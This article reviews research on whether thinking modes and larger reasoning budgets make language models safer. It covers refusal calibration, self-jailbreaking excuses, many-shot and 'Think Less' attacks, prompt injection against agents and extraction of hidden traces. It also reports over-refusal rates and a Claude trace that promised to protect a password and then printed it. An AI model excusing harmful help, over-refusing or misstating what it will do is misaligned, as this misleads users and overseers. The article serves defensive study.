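None of these tests measured over-refusal. Anonymous researchers addressed this in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), which covers 18 models, including five pairs of a reasoning model and a similar model that answers directly. In each of three runs, a model received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive ones from another benchmark, OR-Bench. GPT-4o-mini judged whether it refused. The researchers then calculated

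calibration = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that always makes the right choice scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

| Reasoning model / direct model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 0.71 / 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 0.74 / 0.72 |
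| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 0.47 / 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 0.52 / 0.65 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only reasoning model that clearly beat its partner on both harmful and harmless requests, and the only one that clearly beat its partner at all. OpenAI's o4-mini came third of the 17 models in the main ranking for refusing harmful requests, but it also refused almost half of the harmless ones and came sixteenth for calibration.

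Only the Qwen3 pair comes close to an on/off comparison. The researchers describe it as one base model with a thinking toggle, but they list the two versions as separate models, so their later training may also differ. The version without thinking did better on both kinds of request, which fits the result for the 235B model in *SafeRBench*. Both versions refused the same 85.3 per cent of the harmful requests, so an attacker who tried each request once on each version would have avoided a refusal on about 15 per cent. An attacker with only the thinking version would have done so on about 11 per cent.

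The other pairs compare different models, so their results reflect differences in training as well as thinking. A further comparison, between R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, suggests that training is the larger factor. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, which the researchers believe included a reward for harmlessness in both the trace and the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without the reinforcement learning. In the same run, R1 refused 85 per cent of harmful requests and the distilled model refused 65 per cent, even though the distilled model wrote longer traces. Each refused 8 per cent of harmless requests. The distilled model is also about a twentieth of R1's size, which could explain part of the gap.

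The study's best evidence for deliberation comes from the traces. GPT-4o-mini sorted 2,844 of them by how seriously the model that produced each trace considered whether to refuse. When the model treated the decision as an open question, it was right on about 81 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, it was right on 97 per cent of the harmless requests but only 61 per cent of the harmful ones. The pattern held among only those prompts that had drawn both kinds of trace from different models. But deliberation did not guarantee a good decision. Qwen3 235B Thinking deliberated most often, in 85 per cent of its traces, and had the worst calibration of all the models. When it got a request wrong that the other version got right, it had usually deliberated first.

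An earlier exercise also produced different results when comparing models than when comparing modes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that reasoning models tended to do best across the tests, and that its own o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one jailbreak scenario, though, the Claude models did better with reasoning disabled. Both findings can be true because o3 also had different training from OpenAI's non-reasoning models, whereas the Claude comparison changed only the mode. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, and all of these models are now several generations old.

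### How much the trace decides

Both sides of the dispute assume that a model decides whether to refuse while it reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested that assumption on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using about 2,500 harmful prompts and at least as many harmless ones. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

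They first trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace whether it would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only the first word did little better than guessing. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, just before the model began to write.

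A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. Many requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that any sensible reasoning would reach the same result. The model's internal state might also indicate which way the reasoning is likely to go.

Ri and colleagues cut reasoning traces short to see when it became fixed whether a model would refuse. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of each, and generated eight answers from each version. They measured disagreement among those answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, about the level when one answer in twenty differs from the rest, so later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. The test reveals less about the first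 fifth, where a model may do most of its thinking about safety.

The researchers also compared thinking with no thinking. They generated 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and took the majority outcome. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70 to 97 per cent of prompts had the same outcome with and without thinking. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi comply more with both types and made GPT-OSS refuse more of both.

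Scoring each prompt by its majority outcome understates what an attacker could gain, since a prompt that gets one harmful answer in 32 attempts still counts as refused. But Ri and colleagues reached the same conclusion with looser measures that counted any shift in the refusal rate. This conclusion seriously challenges the idea that thinking gives models better judgement about harm, because thinking mostly made these four models more willing or less willing to help with everything.

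Traces often look more thoughtful than this. Some contain a swing, where the model seems to shift from refusing towards helping, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues used three frontier models to label the sentences in traces for 500 prompts, then generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

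### Self-jailbreaking

A model sometimes recognises that a request is harmful, then invents a reason to help. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model noted that this was a serious crime, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. In other traces, models assumed that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story.

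Yong and Bach tested nine such models and the original models they came from on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. A language model rated each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5, and the threshold for a successful attack was 2. Attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the original models and 60 to 95 per cent of the time on the reasoning versions. Self-jailbreaking appeared in the trace in only 20 to 60 per cent of the successful attacks, so many of them had some other cause.

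The models don't seem to have learned these excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that data. The models could also still recognise harmful prompts. When Yong and Bach asked three of them whether the same prompts were safe, they answered correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time.

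To look for the cause, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They used pairs of opposite instructions to find two directions in these activations. One tracks willingness to comply, and the other tracks how harmful the model takes a request to be. They then ran three tests.

- **Before the trace.** At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than the Qwen model it came from. Reasoning training had made it more willing to help before it wrote a word.
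- **Replacing the excuse.** When the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. Across 102 hand-checked cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less.
- **Restoring the sense of harm.** The researchers pushed the model's activations towards "harmful" immediately after the excuse. The harder they pushed, the more often the model refused.

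The replacement test is good evidence that the excuses themselves change the model's internal state, because everything before them was identical, but it doesn't show how often removing an excuse would have changed the final answer. The last test connects the internal state to answers, but the same push might make the model more cautious about any request, whether or not it had made an excuse. Most of this evidence also comes from a single 7B model.

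The first test fits well with the findings of Ri and colleagues. If training has already made a model inclined to comply, the excuse may partly cause the harmful answer and partly result from a decision already under way.

Mao and colleagues also use the term self-jailbreak, but more broadly, for any trace in which the model recognises a risk and then overrides that judgement. Such traces accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7 per cent of those from DeepSeek-R1. Most often, in 57 to 59 per cent of cases, the model assumed that adding a warning made the answer acceptable. The second most common form, at 37 to 41 per cent, was reinterpreting the user's intent as innocent.

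These shares probably exaggerate the effect of the trace. If overriding a correct judgement caused 80 per cent of the harmful answers, turning thinking off should remove most of them. In the researchers' own WildJailbreak test, doing so cut the number of harmful answers by only 14 per cent for the 8B model, 9 per cent for the 14B model and 26 per cent for the 32B model. Some reasoning may have leaked into the answers with thinking off, but more likely Qwen3 would have answered many of these requests even without reasoning.

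Developers can reduce the problem with a little safety training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety from the STAR-1 dataset, and it then refused over 95 per cent of harmful requests without losing its mathematical ability. Excuses still appeared in about 37 per cent of the traces behind its safe answers, but the model no longer acted on them.

The main results for the retrained model don't show whether it also refused more harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a small set of safety examples, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9 to 41.0 per cent, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0 to 45.5 per cent. Training GPT-OSS-20B on the same data had the opposite effect, raising compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent and cutting refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9 to 14.8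 per cent.

### Why the findings conflict

The type of attack probably explains much of the conflict between results on mid-sized Qwen3 models. Thinking made these models safer in *SafeRBench*, where the requests had no added jailbreak, and less safe in the tests by Mao and colleagues and by Yang, which used jailbreaks. A jailbreak often supplies a fictional or educational excuse that the model can develop in its reasoning trace, whereas a model given a plain request has to invent its own. No one has tested this explanation directly by giving a model the same requests with and without a jailbreak, with thinking on and off, and having the same judge score all the responses.

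Model size also matters, but not consistently. *SafeRBench* found that the effect of thinking reversed twice as models grew, while Mao and colleagues found that its direction was the same at 8B, 14B and 32B. Training may matter more than size. R1 and its imitator wrote similar reasoning but made different decisions, and training on 50 examples was enough to change s1.1-7B substantially.

Different judges and prompts can produce very different figures for the same model. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent under GCG on one of Yang's two sets of requests and 26.0 per cent on the other. The rate was 41.4 per cent in the test by Mao and colleagues and 86.9 per cent in the one by Ri and colleagues, who chose harder prompts. The definition of failure also varies. In *SafeRBench*, about 70 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers contained no explicit refusal, yet their average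 harmfulness was only about 10 on a scale of 100. Many of those answers presumably steered the user towards something safe. A judge that scores refusal and one that scores harm could disagree about most of them.

Judging the trace as well as the final answer can also bias a comparison against thinking mode, because there is no separate trace to penalise when thinking is off. Mao and colleagues judged final answers. Yang's judges seem to have read the trace too, since Yang blames words in the trace for the failures of a simpler judging method. Whether judges should read the trace depends on whether users can see it.

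Counting over-refusal changes the ranking again, and the result depends on how much weight the evaluator gives it. GPT-4.1 Mini is far better calibrated than o4-mini if refusing a harmless request counts as much as failing to refuse a harmful one, but the two are equally well calibrated if failing to refuse a harmful request counts nine times as much.

### What a caller can infer about a model

Whether a model reasons is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. Small Qwen3 hybrids are probably easier to jailbreak with thinking on, since two independent tests found this and the results for small vision-language models are similar. That expectation doesn't carry over to plain requests, to other model families or even to much larger Qwen3 models. The experiments covered none of the leading models of late 2026, several of which don't allow thinking to be turned off.

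A sensible-looking trace is weak evidence that the answer will be safe. Models often identify a request as illegal and then help with it, sometimes with a warning. OpenAI reported that in one of the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 identified an attempt to extract a password, said in its trace that it would not reveal it, and then printed it in the answer. A caller who monitors traces for signs of concern would have wrongly concluded that the model had protected the password.

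Asking a model not to think is also a poor substitute for turning thinking off. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tested seven reasoning models with a system prompt telling them to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. Five of them kept reasoning. Calibration fell for all seven, with the largest drop, 0.31, in GPT-5 Nano, one of the five. The instruction evidently affected refusals even where it didn't stop the reasoning.

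Reliably finding out which mode is safer requires testing both on the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, with the same judge and several answers to each. A small test may be inconclusive. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the anonymous researchers could reliably detect only differences in calibration of about 0.14 or more, and Mao and colleagues needed 2,000 requests to detect a gap of 3 percentage points. The prompts also have to be difficult. When the anonymous researchers replaced the harmless benchmark requests with 25 from real conversations and used 25 harmful ones, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both scored a perfect 1.00, and the large gap between them disappeared.

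## Whether a larger reasoning budget resists attack better

Comparisons of thinking on and off measure the effect of thinking at all, but a provider worried about attacks could also have its model think for longer. That would help if the attack success rate falls as the amount of reasoning grows.

The claim that longer reasoning lowers the attack success rate comes from OpenAI's early work on reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while producing its response. On many tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any training against the attacks.

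### Clear rules and unclear ones

More reasoning reduced attack success most consistently on tasks with one right answer. In one set of tests, the researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. A "many-shot" attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. In a browsing test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page telling the model to output a particular word, and enough reasoning also defeated this attack in most settings.

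The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, success first rose with compute and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe this is because a model with very little reasoning couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. An attacker with access to the model's weights could also optimise the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Thinking for longer helped against this attack on nearly every task, but with enough optimised tokens and no limit on their values, the attack succeeded almost every time.

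The researchers combined 60 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each prompt. These scores improved almost steadily as compute increased. But a second language model that wrote its own attacks and revised them after each failure succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule but can't settle what the rule should be. The attacking model often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for general information that OpenAI's policy might allow. The judge compared the answer with the original harmful request, so it could count a permitted answer as a successful attack.

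Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five compute levels without knowing which level they faced. They wrote 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Compute level | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
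| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Level 1 was the easiest to attack. Level 5 took about twice as many attempts, but the testers still succeeded after about 23 on average. Levels 2 to 4 barely differed, and each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so small differences mean little. The percentages for reused prompts may exaggerate the benefit of compute, because the prompts tried at level 1 may have been stronger. Those prompts had all worked at a higher level, whereas the ones tried at level 5 had worked only at a lower one.

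### Too little reasoning, and too much

An operator who asks for a lot of reasoning doesn't always get it, because models adjust how much they reason to the input. Zaremba and colleagues exploited this with an attack they call "Think Less", which takes a many-shot attack with 64 examples and adds text meant to shorten the model's reasoning. On o1-mini, the added text greatly reduced the reasoning and often made the attack more successful. It had much less effect on o1-preview, though a different wording might have worked better.

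The researchers point out that a defender can watch for unusually short reasoning. This is probably harder with today's adaptive models, which often reason little or not at all about easy requests. They also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning. Most had not, and some had lengthened it.

At every compute level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5 per cent than when it was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes produced such attacks without being instructed to, distracting the model with unrelated problems.

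This is compatible with the finding that more compute helps on average. Raising the level makes the model reason more on every input, while the longest traces at a given level come from particular inputs that may be unusually difficult. A confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and succeed, without the extra reasoning causing the success. Zaremba and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a long trace doesn't guarantee a careful decision. An attacker may also want long reasoning just to increase the operator's costs.

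### Forcing open models to think for longer

OpenAI disclosed little about how it varied the amount of reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a public method, budget forcing, on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The software running the model counts the tokens in the trace. If the model starts to stop before reaching its budget, the software adds "Wait," and the model continues. Once the model reaches the budget, the software ends the trace and adds "Final Answer:" to make it respond. Budget forcing controls the length of the trace much more tightly than an effort level does, but it requires control over the model's output.

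The researchers tested reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens against three kinds of attack: prompt injection, prompt extraction and plain harmful requests. In prompt extraction, a user tries to make the model reveal a secret in its system prompt. The harmful requests covered 45 categories, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused them.

Longer reasoning generally helped against injection and extraction. As QwQ-32B's budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its resistance rose from about 35 to 75 per cent for injections and from about 60 to 80 per cent for extraction attempts. Wu and colleagues credit their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent at every budget. Both results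 agree with OpenAI's finding that extra reasoning helps most when the rule is clear.

### When an attacker can read the trace

These gains apply only when the attacker sees just the final answer. Many open-weight models display their reasoning traces, so Wu and colleagues also judged the traces alone. They counted a trace as a failure if it contained the unwanted material anywhere, regardless of the final answer. On this measure, resistance fell as the budget grew. The table shows examples of both the gains and the declines, from different models.

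| Attack | Final answer only, 100 → 16,000 tokens | Trace only, 100 → 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B resists 35% → 75% | R1-Qwen-14B resists about 90% → below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B resists 60% → 80% | R1-Qwen-14B's resistance falls by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B refuses about 70% throughout | Models' resistance falls by 20–40% |

The two columns are consistent. A model that starts to follow an injected instruction can correct itself later in the trace, and a longer trace gives it more chances to do so. But an attacker who is reading the trace has already seen whatever it revealed before the correction, and a longer trace can only reveal more. Some decline in that case was therefore almost inevitable, and the experiment mainly measured its size.

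A longer reasoning trace has more chances to include something harmful. Suppose each step independently has a probability p of containing harmful content. As with repeated attack attempts, the probability that at least one of n steps does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, a harmful step appears in 9.5 per cent of 100-step traces and 63 per cent of 1,000-step traces. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any model.

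In real traces, the risk varies from step to step. At a constant risk of 0.001, practically every 16,000-step trace would contain something harmful, yet resistance on harmful requests fell by only 20 to 40 per cent. The risk probably drops once a model has settled on refusing, which would fit Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of a trace. Wu and colleagues' proof of their version of the formula requires only that the risk never fall below some minimum. The formula is therefore a valid warning about very long traces, but it predicts the failure rate at a particular length poorly.

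How much a bad trace matters depends on the attacker's goal. A prompt injection usually aims to change the final output or trigger an action, so an injected instruction that appears in the trace but isn't followed does little harm. In an extraction attack, a secret that appears in a visible trace has already leaked, even if the trace mentions it only as something to protect. Dangerous instructions in a visible trace have likewise leaked, even if a refusal follows. The drop measured for prompt injection is therefore the least worrying in practice, although it is the largest.

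### Whether hidden traces stay hidden

Hiding the reasoning trace preserves the benefit of longer reasoning only if attackers can't recover the trace. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. They succeeded at least ten times against each model, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI disclosed an operation to extract protected reasoning from its models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Such campaigns aim to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its output. Someone looking for harmful content or a hidden password could also want the traces.

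A hidden trace can also do damage without anyone reading it, because some models call tools while they reason. An injected instruction may therefore trigger an action before the model writes its answer. To test this, Wu and colleagues told open-weight models that they could call tools from within their traces. As the budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of injections that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100 to about 87 per cent. The models had no real tools and no training in using them this way, so the result shows a possible weakness but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in commercial agents.

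### Why some models benefit more than others

Extra reasoning helped OpenAI's models much less when the attack was hidden in an image. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with small changes designed to mislead image models, a version of o1 misclassified 46 per cent, and still misclassified 39 per cent at the highest compute level shown.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest as an explanation that reasoning can't protect a model if the attack has left it unable to understand the input. Under their "robustness from inference compute hypothesis", extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to handle attacked inputs correctly, should therefore make later reasoning more useful.

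The researchers compared three related vision-language models, one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. An attacker with access to the weights changed an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The researchers told the model to trust an accurate text description over the image, and added compute by repeating that description up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when each colour value could change by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255.

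| Adversarial training | No description | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 steps | 7.4 steps |
| A little | 6.7 steps | 9.2 steps |
| A lot | 25.4 steps | 63.2 steps |

The model that was already hardest to attack gained by far the most. When the limit on the attacker's changes to the image was cut to a quarter, the lightly trained model also gained noticeably, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This supports the hypothesis, since smaller changes leave the image closer to what the model saw in training. But repeating a description makes the model process more input without making it reason, so this test is only indirect evidence about thinking budgets.

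In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked the same three models to classify the Attack-Bard pictures with and without reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0 to 44.5 per cent for the model with no adversarial training, from 56.0 to 65.5 per cent for the lightly trained one and from 62.0 to 73.0 per cent for the heavily trained one. The researchers count only the last two gains as real because the first missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. But the three gains are fairly similar, and 200 pictures are too few to establish that they differ.

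The best evidence comes from changing only one part of a single model, which is a fairer test than comparing separately trained models. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model trained to reason, gained little resistance from thousands of extra reasoning tokens. It gained significantly more after researchers gave its image-processing part light adversarial training.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unaltered pictures. With reasoning, the two models that had it reached 71.0 and 72.5 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for the model without it. The attacks in these tests were all on images, so it is still a conjecture that the same principle explains which models benefit from reasoning about text jailbreaks.

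### Effort levels on newer models

The measured effects of a larger reasoning budget are much smaller on newer models than in OpenAI's original tests. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and tested it against GPT-5.6 Terra at three effort levels. Their main benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 test cases in which an agent handles shopping, software projects or everyday tasks.

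| Effort level | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Higher effort reduced attack success slightly. The difference between low and high effort was about 5 points, which is close to what chance could produce with this many cases, though the effort levels ranked in the same order overall on a second benchmark. But on the software tasks, attacks succeeded within ten attempts in 61.1 per cent of cases at high effort, compared with 58.3 per cent at medium. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only against the medium setting, so one trained against high effort might succeed more often.

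The choice of model mattered far more than its reasoning effort. Within ten attempts, the same attacker succeeded in 93.8 per cent of cases against the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna and 7.3 per cent against the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had never trained against. An operator worried about prompt injection would gain much more by moving from Terra to Sol than by raising Terra's effort.

*RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that deal with the physical world, includes results for Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases. Prompt injections succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time with reasoning off, 66.8 per cent at medium and 66.5 per cent at high. The success rates of three attacks hidden in images barely changed. The model's average output was only slightly longer at high than at medium, 2,080 tokens compared with 1,958, so the near-identical results at those two settings don't show that extra reasoning is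 useless. A test of effort levels needs to report how much the model wrote, because the name of a setting may be a poor guide to that.

Research on ordinary tasks gives another reason to doubt that each higher effort level is just a safer version of the one below. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed on some that lower effort had solved. When they moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on 89 computer tasks, it solved five that it had failed at high but failed eight that it had solved, so the total fell from 76 to 73. Each task ran only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals at rates comparable to chance.

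If resistance to attack behaves like task success, some attacks that fail at low effort will work at high effort. Even if these reversals are due to chance, an attacker who can try every effort level can exploit them.

Agents also tend to do more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh on coding tasks it solved at every effort level. In a version of the benchmark that blocked most internet access, it tried to look up answers online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at low and 68.2 per cent at xhigh. An agent that searches more will probably read more text written by strangers and so encounter more prompt injections. Its total risk could therefore rise even if extra reasoning helps it resist each one. This is an inference from the model's behaviour on harmless tasks, and a benchmark that plants a fixed number of injections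 wouldn't detect such a rise.

Time limits can make high effort even worse. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents had 25 minutes to repair a faulty neural network. Across 42 problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37 per cent at medium effort and 28 per cent at xhigh, although it fully solved slightly more problems at xhigh. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test based on the video game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high, while its response time more than doubled from low to high. Neither test involved an attacker, but a security system that must respond quickly faces a similar trade-off.

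### Detectors that think

One such system is a detector, a model that checks incoming prompts for attacks before another model acts on them. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested general-purpose language models in this role for Singapore's public-service chatbots. Their test set had 770 harmless prompts, mostly chosen to be realistic or easily mistaken for attacks, and 159 attacks generated by another model.

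They scored each detector by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). In the thinking condition, Gemini and Claude models had a budget of 1,024 tokens, and GPT models ran at low effort. Every model they compared had a lower F1 score with thinking on.

Even with thinking off, each detector had to classify the prompt's purpose, assess the possible harm and write a short critique of its own first judgement before giving a verdict. Le and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning only added complexity to a task that their instructions had already broken into steps. A detector asked for a simple yes or no might benefit more from thinking. Le and colleagues also tested only a small amount of thinking, on models that are now about a year old or older. With so few attacks, some of the differences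 may be due to chance.

With thinking turned off, the detector with the best F1 score, GPT-5.1, had a precision of 97.7 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent, so it missed about one attack in five. It took about four seconds per prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite took 1.5 seconds and caught 86.8 per cent of the attacks, but about 18 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

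## Prompt injection against agents with thinking on and off

An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a web page, an email or a code file usually can't choose the thinking mode of the agent that reads it. The developer normally has chosen the mode, and needs to know which is safer for the agent's job. The attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as forwarding private messages or deleting files, rather than produce forbidden text as in a jailbreak. Some attackers may only want to run up the operator's bill.

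Even a low success rate can be serious, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. A successful injection is easier to score than a refusal, because a program can check whether the agent sent the message or deleted the file.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each model, give the most detailed public results by thinking mode. In a comparison of four companies' disclosures in spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic broke down its injection results by the kind of environment the agent works in.

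### How Anthropic runs the tests

Three of these environments have results with thinking on and off: coding, computer use (operating a desktop through its graphical interface) and web browsing. The coding and computer-use attacks come from Shade, the security company Gray Swan's automated tool, which learns from earlier attempts. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For browsing, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and each model faces ten attempts per environment.

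The cards report the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, 0.54 per cent of computer-use attempts succeeded with thinking on. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts made in each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 66 per cent of scenarios would have had at least one. An attacker facing that model would gain far more from finding a vulnerable scenario than from repeating attempts in the others.

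Anthropic also tests its models with added safeguards, mainly probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal activations. They check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A stronger option, called auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

### Coding

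Thinking made several models much harder to hijack in the coding tests. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt and, in brackets, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. The first four rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and the last two from its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026).

| Coding | Model alone, thinking on | Model alone, thinking off | With probes, thinking on | With probes, thinking off |
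|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% (90%) | 45.3% (100%) | 3.0% (80%) | 8.7% (100%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.3% (60%) | 10.4% (92.5%) | 0.4% (25%) | 1.8% (52.5%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0% (57.5%) | 17.4% (95%) | 2.1% (37.5%) | 4.1% (65%) |
| Mythos Preview | 0% (0%) | 0.03% (2.5%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (67.5%) | 3.6% (72.5%) | 0.4% (27.5%) | 0.4% (30%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (17.5%) | 0.15% (10%) | 0.1% (12.5%) | 0.2% (17.5%) |

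For the first three models, turning thinking off multiplied the attack success rate per attempt by 2.5 to 4.5. The gap was much smaller for Opus 5. It reversed for Sonnet 5, but too few attacks succeeded for that to mean much. Thinking may matter less once training has made a model resistant.

The September results replace those in the July card for Opus 5. Gray Swan found after the July card that its "without thinking" runs for the Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, because the API now turns thinking on unless the caller sets it otherwise. The July card had reported success rates of 0.56 per cent with thinking on and 0.41 per cent with it supposedly off, which suggested that thinking made no difference. Other developers' comparisons could easily contain the same mistake, since even a specialist security firm overlooked the default setting.

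Opus 5's rate with thinking on also rose, from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent, which that error doesn't explain. The most likely cause is fallback, included for the first time in the September tests, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers any request that the biology or cybersecurity classifiers flag. The attacker probably hadn't become stronger, because Sonnet 5's rate with thinking on stayed at 0.3 per cent. Another comparison is between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts against Mythos 5 in July, and in 9.70 per cent against Fable 5, tested with fallback, in September.

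This indirectly supports the idea that planted text could move a victim's agent to a more vulnerable model, although the tests don't show an attacker triggering the switch on purpose. Fallback didn't raise the attack success rate on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06 per cent of the runs in which Fable 5.1 handed over to Opus 4.8 and 0.07 per cent of those it handled itself. The two benchmarks' results may differ because Gray Swan trained the coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and a fallback hands the task to one of those models or a close relative.

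### Computer use

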